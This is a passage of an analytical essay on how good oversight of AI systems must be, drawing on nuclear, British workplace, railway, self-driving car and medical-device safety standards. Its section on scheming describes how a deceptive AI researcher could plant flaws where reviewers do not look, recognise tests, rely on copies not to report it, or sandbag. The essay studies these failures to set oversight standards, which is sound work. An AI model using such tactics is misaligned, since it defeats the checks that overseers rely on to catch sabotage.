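They think it will work badly for alignment. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring its performance and trying again, but they cannot safely test whether it would do something catastrophic by giving it the chance. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as the model's answers to questions designed to test honesty, and judge what these imply. If they judge too favourably, the model may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake. Since each system would help to assess its successor, one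 wrong assessment could also corrupt the next.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that bad behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their deception is obvious. But they warn that safety methods that work on these models may stop working on systems more capable than people.

This argument differs in kind from the other five because it applies equally to people. A human team that wrongly declared a system safe would leave just as little time for correction. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt whether a human error rate would be acceptable, rather than to trust AI less than people.

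### The case for a human standard

Jan Leike proposed in 2022 that developers aim for what he called a minimum viable product, an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as they do and is safe enough to use. That system could then do most of the remaining work, so developers would not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves.

Carlsmith, who defines the goal as matching the best human experts, defends it by comparing it with humans doing the research alone. If people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build a safe AI researcher, which should be no harder, and finish much faster with its help. They would also have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, or they would not recognise a solution. Someone who thinks human judgement is too poor to check an AI's research should therefore also doubt that human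 researchers can succeed on their own.

Carlsmith sees a weakness in this argument. When people review a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have good reason to believe this about an AI, so they may need to examine its work more closely to reach the same confidence. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it isn't obvious whose judgement sets the standard.

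Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment. For instance, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure computer code made it misbehave in many other ways. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary it and see whether a proposed explanation predicts the results. They can also work at computer speed and look inside the model, which gives them better access to their subject than most biologists have. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can check such work about as well as they check other sciences. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, such as an analysis of how a future system might deceive its developers. Nobody can test such an analysis in time, and people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone.

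He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to improve how everything else is checked. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also test whether physicists from other specialities can use a model to reach recent string theory results that the model has never seen.

Bowkis and colleagues accept the distinction but draw it differently, because even an ordinary experiment on an AI system involves deciding which behaviour to look for, how to construct a realistic situation and how to interpret what the system does. A reviewer can rerun the experiment and still overlook a poor choice. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, but he and Bowkis and colleagues disagree about how much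 help people need with that judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first AI researcher without major conceptual advances that only argument could test. If he is right, the comparison with human work holds for most of the work that matters at that stage.

An AI is in some ways easier to check than a person. A developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times and change one detail each time, while a person would remember the earlier attempts. Researchers can also use easy problems to learn about hard ones. For example, if a model trained on simple physics problems solves harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence about even harder problems. A developer can record every command an AI gives and every file it changes. Other AI systems can read the work without getting tired, and they read 84% of the changes at the company He and colleagues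 studied.

These advantages could well raise detection of ordinary mistakes above the human level, but they have limits even for these. The records can be too long for anyone to read, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an AI's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions. An AI reviewer is also likely to make some of the same errors as the AI whose work it reads.

### Scheming

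Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the AI researcher is not scheming, and Carlsmith begins with the same assumption. Without it, the comparison with human work is much weaker, because a scheming AI would put flaws where reviewers do not look, while accidental flaws are no more likely to appear there than elsewhere.

Suppose reviewers read a fifth of all changes carefully and find half of the flaws in what they read, for an overall detection rate of 10%. If an AI makes ten independent accidental mistakes, the reviewers have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which may lead them to the others. If a scheming AI can predict which changes they will read, it puts its flaws in the rest, and they find none. The 10% rate was accurate for accidental mistakes but doesn't measure how well the reviewers detect sabotage.

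Reviewers can recover some of the loss by choosing what to read at random after the AI has finished. But a scheming AI may need only one flaw, which reviewers would still miss 90% of the time, and more often if the AI also made it hard to see.

Carlsmith compares checking an AI's work with reviewing an employee's. A manager who suspects that the employee wants to ruin the company needs a higher standard of review than one who expects honest mistakes or some effort to look good. Scientists have rarely had to meet that higher standard, so the long record of successful human checking in physics or biology is poor evidence that it would catch sabotage. Financial auditors do face deliberate deception, and they are more likely to miss it than honest error.

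The features that make AI easier to check than people help less if the AI is scheming. Repeated tests reveal little if the AI can recognise them and behave well. Another copy of the same model may share its objective and not report what it finds. A scheming AI could also hold back its best ideas (sandbagging), leaving no flaw in the work for a reviewer to find.

Carlsmith, writing in 2025, thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to do expert alignment research would not scheme either. If they did, developers might detect and prevent it. Failing that, developers could still use research from systems that may be scheming, while checking every result strictly and denying the systems any chance to do damage. Carlsmith thinks this could work for experiments, where people can check the results most reliably. He still finds the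 prospect frightening, and would accept it only for long enough to learn how to rule out scheming in later systems.

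## How good oversight must be when the stakes are fixed

An absolute standard keeps risk below a fixed level, whatever other people or systems achieve. It also determines how much oversight must catch. Suppose a new AI system has a probability *p* of containing a hidden danger, and oversight would miss that danger with probability *m*. If the developer never releases a system with a known danger in it, the chance of releasing a dangerous one is p × m. Call the highest chance anyone will tolerate *T*. Then

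**p × m ≤ T, so m ≤ T/p**

With p = 5% and T = 0.1%, the miss rate can be at most 2%, so oversight must catch at least 98% of such dangers. The table gives the required detection rate for other values.

| Chance of a hidden danger (p) | T = 1% | T = 0.1% | T = 0.001% | T = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.998% | 99.9998% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 80% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
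| 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 99.8% |

Where the table shows 0%, a system that nobody had checked would meet the limit. Ordinary human reviewing is good enough only near that corner of the table. A reviewer who finds a third of flaws, as in several of the experiments on human scrutiny, can keep the risk below 0.1% only if p is at most 0.15%. Fagan's inspection teams, who found 82% of flaws, could do so with p up to about 0.55%.

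At the other end, the standard is practically the same as perfection. To show with 95% confidence that oversight catches 98% of dangers, testers could plant about 150 and see whether it found them all. For 99.998%, they would need about 150,000. Nobody could invent that many realistic hidden dangers, so nobody could tell whether oversight met the standard. Someone who thinks p is 50% and will tolerate a one-in-a-million risk is using the same formula as someone content with 80%, though the first person may sound like a perfectionist.

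It matters whether the limit covers the systems a developer assesses or the ones it releases. If 90% of candidates were dangerous, a limit of 0.1% per candidate would let oversight miss about 0.11% of the dangerous ones. But the developer would reject nearly all the dangerous candidates, so about 1% of the systems it released would be dangerous. When few candidates are dangerous, the two versions of the limit are almost identical. A developer that plans many releases also has to divide its total limit among them.

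### When nobody knows how common the danger is

The weak point of the calculation is p. If a developer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, and oversight must again catch 98% to keep the risk below 0.1%. Lowering the optimistic estimate from 0.1% to zero would hardly change the required catch rate. An unsure developer therefore has to prepare for something close to the pessimistic case.

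A further difficulty is that developers estimate p partly from what their oversight finds. If a company's checks have found a hidden danger in 0.1% of its systems, its estimate of the true rate should depend on how good those checks are.

| True detection rate | True p | Share of systems released with a hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.10% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
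| 1% | 10% | 9.9% |

If the company takes 0.1% as the value of p, it will conclude that it could meet a 0.1% limit with no oversight, when it could actually be exceeding the limit by a factor of nine or 99. Worse checks make the danger look rarer, so less checking seems necessary.

The formula also underestimates the risk if p and the miss rate rise together. Suppose two theories about a model are equally likely. On the first, p is 0.1% and oversight misses 10% of dangers. On the second, p is 10% and oversight misses half, because the danger includes scheming and a scheming model hides its flaws. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is then 2.5%, but multiplying the average p by the average miss rate gives only 1.5%.

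Operating experience can supply separate evidence about p, but not quickly enough for very strict limits. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a target for automated cars of one fatal event in ten billion miles. A manufacturer relying on driving alone would need about 30 billion miles without a death to be 95% confident of meeting it. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, calculates that 100,000 hours without a failure give about an even chance of another 100,000, but almost no chance of a billion. The alternative is to start with other reasons for confidence. Rushby argues that engineers who have examined the design and development in great detail can estimate the probability that the software has no faults, which amounts to estimating 1 − p. This is harder for AI models, because nobody understands their workings in detail, and Bloomfield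 and Rushby think that testing them only from the outside, with random tests and simulated attacks, gives very low confidence.

### The American nuclear safety goals

Somebody also has to choose T. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They observe that people seem to tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from planes or trains.

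For decades, American nuclear regulators had no numerical safety goals. They looked for reasonable assurance that a reactor posed no undue risk, and until 1975 they had no method for estimating the size of that risk. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to develop numerical goals, which it adopted in August 1986 after a trial period. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from a plant. The risk to society should be "comparable to or less than" that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should add little to the other risks people face.

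Two numerical limits make these goals more precise. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first limit comes to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission considered 0.1% low enough that people would have no special concern about living near a reactor.

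The Commission also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Its staff worked on a definition of "large" until 1993, then gave up after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health limits. They relied on two simpler figures. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and if it does happen, the chance that the containment fails should be no more than 1 in 10.

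These two figures correspond to p and m, and their product allows one core-damage accident with containment failure per 100,000 reactor-years. Containment that works nine times in ten is good enough because core damage should be so rare. The NRC's advisers had wanted separate limits on prevention and containment because they doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000. AI developers can likewise accept less sensitive oversight if they make dangers rarer. If safer design reduces p from 5% to 0.5%, oversight can meet a 0.1% limit by catching 80% of dangers instead of 98%.

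The NRC did not make its goals a condition for licensing individual plants. In 1990 the Commission explained that estimates were still too uncertain to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". It used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and presumed that a plant following the regulations was adequately safe. The 1983 version of the goals also left out sabotage, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. The risk of scheming by AI is similarly hard to measure.

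### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain combines fixed limits on risk with a duty to reduce risks below them. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is normally unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for the public when they have to bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

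Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must make it as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 court case about whether a coal company should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". An employer should weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

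This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a safety measure costs £300,000 and would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is £200,000. The measure would fail an ordinary comparison, but the employer must adopt it unless a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though it expects employers to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater. Being short of money does not excuse an employer.

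The duty to improve is important because the upper limits rarely affect anyone. Construction workers in 1999/2000 had a fatal accident rate of about 1 in 21,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A rule with only the upper limit would have required nothing more of their employers. Under the British approach, AI oversight that caught 98% of dangers would not be enough if a cheap extra check could catch half of the rest.

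HSE was reviewing its guidance to inspectors in June 2025, but said it did not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. An accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

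The NRC's advisers proposed a formula for this aversion in 1980. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The goals the NRC adopted in 1986 don't include this weighting. They limit the risk to an average individual, which does not depend on how many people live near the plant.

HSE's disaster limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. One simple way to extend it would be to require an accident ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare. The limit for a disaster that killed all eight billion people would then be about one in 800 billion a year. With p at 5%, oversight could miss no more than one danger in 40 billion, which is effectively a demand for perfection. HSE also recognises that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood".

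Few people facing such a decision have used a limit this strict. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. That is more than two million times the figure extrapolated from HSE's rule. Compton was also weighing the risk against possibly losing a war to an enemy with the bomb, whereas a chemical company can usually build its plant somewhere else.

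### The cost of waiting

A limit can also be too strict. In *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND asked how safe automated cars should be before people could buy them. They modelled 500 scenarios to compare allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

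In the long term, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the early policy led to fewer deaths over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions. Kalra described waiting for flawless cars as "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

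Human drivers kill about 35,000 people a year in the United States. On a simplified calculation, if automated cars did all the driving and were 10% safer, they would save 3,500 lives a year, so delaying their release by ten years would lead to 35,000 more deaths. The cars would also improve sooner if they were already on the road. Waiting could save more lives only if early release held back later progress, for example because a few shocking crashes turned the public against the technology.

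The argument depends on the cars being safer from the first day than what they replace. Each crash also kills a limited number of people, engineers learn from it, and regulators can take a bad model off the road. By contrast, an AI system that could cause an irreversible global catastrophe adds a new risk instead of reducing an old one, unless it prevents other catastrophes of that size.

Even so, the harm from delay counts. Suppose an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year, and another year of safety work would cut its chance of killing all eight billion people from 0.1% to 0.05%. The extra year would prevent four million deaths on average and allow 100,000, so waiting is clearly better. This is true even if we have no special aversion to disasters and place no value on future generations. But if the year's work would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 80,000, waiting would lead to more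 deaths than it prevented.

RAND's method therefore still applies to irreversible harm, but it leads to a different conclusion. Delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk enough, and in this example that justifies a much stricter standard than "10% better than people". It doesn't justify waiting for zero risk, or waiting at all if only use can resolve the remaining uncertainty. Counting the value of future generations would make even very small reductions in risk worth a long delay. But one developer's delay may achieve little if another releases a similar system in the meantime.

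### Numerical limits for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless the companies took adequate precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed the resulting frameworks that year and complained that these contained too little about which risks were tolerable. They also warned that a minor risk can become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale.

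The thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2024 and 2025 mainly describe capabilities. If a model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. None of the three companies set a maximum probability of catastrophe in those documents. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither definition includes a maximum probability, whereas HSE's limit for industrial disasters specifies both severity and probability.

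xAI adopted some numerical release criteria in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. These are limits on behaviour in tests. Without knowing how many people would ask the dangerous questions, and what they could do with the answers, nobody can convert the first one into a level of risk. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities. They may also use risk estimates, but the code sets no common limit.

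Some researchers want developers to estimate the probability of disaster directly. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead considers the probability that a safety case's claim is true, which a decision maker needs to know. The claim is usually that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. The paper argues that putting a probability on the claim could show developers which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

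The overall risk depends on both probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. If the chance would be 1% when the developer is wrong, the 5% chance of being wrong alone contributes 0.05% to the overall risk, which is 500 times the stated limit. A very small T therefore requires extreme confidence in the safety case as well as in the system.

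Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), argue that nobody can yet make such estimates reliably enough to base release decisions mainly on them. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know where people will use it, and the outcome may depend on deliberate misuse or on scheming. Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, use that figure to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

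The NRC's experience supports using a number as a guide before anyone can enforce it. But the NRC could check its goals against detailed risk estimates for a sample of real plants, and AI regulators have no estimates as well tested. Until they do, they could follow HSE's approach, which calls for stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm could be irreversible.

A developer accepts some risk even if it never sets a numerical limit. If it believes that its system has about a 5% chance of being dangerous and that its oversight catches about 80% of dangers, it accepts about a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous system.

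## Choosing and justifying the comparator

A regulator who cannot defend a numerical limit on risk may instead set a comparative standard, which requires a system to be at least as safe as something people already live with. The hard part is choosing the comparator. The standard also assumes that a risk people tolerate is acceptable.

### Does accepted mean acceptable?

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known case for that assumption in the journal *Science* in 1969. He supposed that society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between a technology's risks and benefits. If so, researchers can infer from accident statistics how much risk people will accept, without asking them.

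Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure, and the benefit in dollars, for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what people spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary activities by what they added to people's income. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

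Starr's method treats existing risks, and the way they are shared, as if people had approved them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues replied that people may live with a risk because they do not know about it, especially if it is a chemical that causes cancer decades later. They may also have no safer choice, since car buyers can only choose among the cars that manufacturers sell. And a total of risks and benefits leaves out who gets which. A factory's neighbours may breathe its smoke while its owners, who live elsewhere, take the profits.

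The researchers also asked 76 people, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the risks were too high, and they saw little connection between how risky something was and how much good it did. But they thought activities with greater benefits should be allowed more risk. Their answers therefore supported Starr's view of the trade-off people want, but not his view that existing risks already reflect it.

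A survey of 76 people from one civic group is small and unrepresentative, and respondents can tell a researcher that cars should be safer without giving anything up. Starr's data at least came from people who bore the consequences of their choices. Even so, his critics only needed to show that people can accept a risk for reasons other than approval, and they did.

This weakens the argument from human fallibility, which assumes that we accept science that people have checked imperfectly. Few patients know that reviewers found only about a third of the major errors planted in medical papers, and no patient chose the reviewers, so the lack of objections from patients is poor evidence that finding a third is enough.

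### Seven candidates

Suppose a software company is considering an AI reviewer that finds 65% of security flaws. The table compares it with seven others, using invented detection rates.

| Comparator | Flaws found | Does the AI match it? | Decision it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human reviewer | 35% | Yes | Whether wide use would improve on typical work | A few very bad performers can drag the average down |
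| Competent reviewer | 55% | Yes | Whether to let the AI do the job unsupervised | People may agree on the label without ever measuring the performance |
| Best reviewer available | 80% | No | Who should check the most dangerous code | There are too few such people to check everything |
| Process the AI would replace | 75% | No | Whether to make the switch | It is easy to overlook part of the old process |
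| Previous version of the AI | 50% | Yes | Whether to install an update | The old version may have been poor, and small declines add up |
| A rival's AI | 60% | Yes | Which product to buy | Both may be inadequate |
| Best feasible alternative | 85% | No | Which arrangement to adopt | Whoever would pay for it has a reason to call it infeasible |

The AI passes four comparisons and fails three. Its seller can truthfully advertise that it beats the average reviewer, last year's model and the competition. But the company's two human reviewers and scanning program together find 75% of the flaws, so replacing them all with the AI would raise the share missed from 25% to 35%. The best arrangement the company can afford, keeping them all and adding the AI, would find 85%.

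An average needs particular care when a minority cause most of the harm. If nine drivers each have one crash per million miles and the tenth has 11, the average is two. A machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles beats the average but crashes more often than nine of the ten drivers. Replacing all ten with machines would still prevent a quarter of the crashes, but replacing only the nine safer drivers would increase the total.

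Comparing the best feasible alternatives is closest to what Demsetz recommended, and it is the only one of the seven comparisons that is always relevant to deciding what to do. Not deploying the system is normally one of the alternatives. This comparison is difficult because people have to agree on what is feasible. Carlsmith's standard for alignment research, matching the best human experts, belongs in the third row, although he defends it partly by arguing that the feasible alternative is those same experts working alone.

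### The French railway rule

French law includes a comparative safety standard that railway engineers call GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "overall at least equivalent". A 2003 decree requires anyone who builds or modifies a metro, tram or similar guided system to make it at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as existing systems that provide a comparable service.

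The rule suits an industry with long records and a good level of safety. An engineer who replaces a metro's drivers with software can look up how often trains with drivers had accidents. The standard also tends to rise, because later lines may have to match each safer line that opens.

The word "overall" lets designers accept more of one danger in return for less of another. An automatic train, for example, may brake more reliably than a driver but be worse at noticing a coat caught in a door. It can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose a transport network causes 100 deaths over several decades, 80 of passengers and 20 of bystanders, and a new system would cause 40 passenger deaths and 35 bystander deaths over the same period. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but bystander deaths would rise by 75%.

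Comparing a new system with existing ones gives little guidance if none of them is comparable. It also assumes that the existing systems are safe enough. If the old trains had an unacceptable accident rate, an equally dangerous new train would still meet the standard.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain chose a human comparator for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles for deciding which vehicles are safe enough. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal benchmark for people's driving.

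The government published its draft in June 2026, in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). It recalls that the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in Britain, had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

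Everyone who answered the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent driver as the standard and 39% opposed it. Some thought that standard too low for machines that never get tired, and others feared that developers could not meet it.

The government proposes a safety level equivalent to that of a careful and competent driver. It argues that this is already above average, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that inventing one could delay vehicles that would save lives. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

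The draft sets no target for crash rates. The government considered one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to show whether they meet it. Local collision records are also unreliable in places. Officials will instead judge behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. The government believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This prediction is plausible, but a machine could drive smoothly through an examiner's test and still have a rare fault that no human driver has.

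The Act's second aim is for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. Roads can become more dangerous even if each self-driving car is safer than the driver it replaced. If self-driving cars have 40% fewer crashes per mile but people travel twice as far because the cars are so convenient, a town that had 100 crashes a year will have 120.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would also require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

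An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, gives this driver exact abilities. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking, about three quarters of gravitational acceleration, 0.6 seconds later. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the model driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. A computer that started to brake after 0.2 seconds would need only about 11.5 metres. At gaps between these two distances, the model driver would crash but the computer could avoid it, so a manufacturer that only had to match the model driver could build a system that has avoidable crashes.

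### Waymo against different drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars were in 79% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo repeated this figure to Claims Journal in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

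Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and puts the reduction at 82%. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. It bases the human figure on police records from the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported.

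Outside researchers reached a broadly similar result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. But they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which do not publish their mileage.

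The size of the advantage depends on the humans in the comparison and on what counts as a crash.

| Human benchmark | What it counts | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in Waymo's cities | Injury crashes | 82% |
| The same, without the allowance for unreported crashes | Injury crashes | About 74% |
| San Francisco drivers | Injury crashes | 90% |
| Phoenix drivers | Injury crashes | 71% |
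| All drivers in the four cities IIHS studied | Crashes a person would report | 68% |
| San Francisco drivers (IIHS) | Crashes a person would report | 35% |
| All insured drivers | Injury claims | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars | Injury claims | 90% |

Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar from city to city, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. The human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo therefore looks better in San Francisco mainly because human drivers there have more injury crashes per mile. Measured against the Phoenix benchmark, its San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. This shows how much the choice of comparator can change the percentage, although Phoenix would be the wrong benchmark for deciding whether San Francisco should allow the taxis, since Phoenix's streets are easier.

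The last two rows come from a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Comparing Waymo with the newest cars, which often have automatic braking, barely changes the result. Waymo's injury claim rate is 8% of the rate for cars in general and 10% of the rate for new cars, so new cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than cars in general.

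None of these benchmarks represents Britain's careful and competent driver. Waymo describes a similar driver, unimpaired and with "eyes on the conflict", but cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. We can still make a rough comparison by assuming a rate. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo has 64% fewer than they do. If they have a fifth as many, Waymo has 11% fewer. Waymo would do worse than careful drivers only if their rate were below about 18% of the average, which seems unlikely because even a driver who never makes a mistake is sometimes hit by others.

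Simulations suggest that the software's advantage over an attentive driver is real but much smaller. In 2022, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from part of Arizona and replaced the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with either their software or a model of an attentive driver. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, and the model of the attentive driver avoided 62.5%. The company was testing its own product on a small set of crashes.

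Waymo uses the comparison with average drivers to check its safety case after release, not as proof that its cars are safe enough. Some road-safety advocates consider the comparison too easy to win. Streetsblog USA reported the IIHS study under the headline *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*. Both views are compatible with letting the taxis operate. The taxis mostly replace ordinary drivers, so the ordinary driver is a reasonable comparator for that decision. The best design Waymo could feasibly build is a better comparator for deciding how much safer to make its next version.

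### How a series of comparisons led to a faulty hip

People at least compare each new driving system with human drivers. In American medical regulation, the comparator is usually another product, and it changes each time.

Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk medical devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new questions of safety. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products sold before the law existed. The FDA had never systematically tested most of those products. The Supreme Court remarked in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety".

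DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moves in a metal cup. The company began selling it in the United States in 2005 without having to test it in a clinical trial first. The cup came from another DePuy implant, which was designed to resurface a hip instead of replacing it and did not have FDA approval. DePuy combined the cup with a conventional stem and pointed to similar hips already on sale.

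In a 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. It led back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, such as the McKee-Farrar and the Ring. Most surgeons had given these up in the 1970s for hips with a plastic cup, which lasted longer. The equivalence process did not take that experience into account, because a device that had failed commercially could still serve as a predicate.

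The ASR's cup was shallower than most, and the ball tended to wear against its edge and shed particles of cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, concluded that the process could not generally establish that devices were safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process, but Congress kept it. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way. Most are small variations on familiar products, and a full trial of every new bandage or thermometer would cost more than it was worth. But in 2016 the agency began to require direct evidence of safety for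 metal-on-metal hip implants.

Even a careful regulator can lose ground through a series of comparisons. Suppose that 3% of the original implants fail within five years, and that a new device counts as equivalent if its failure rate is no more than 5% higher than its predicate's. If every manufacturer uses the whole margin, the rate after *n* steps is

**3% × 1.05ⁿ**

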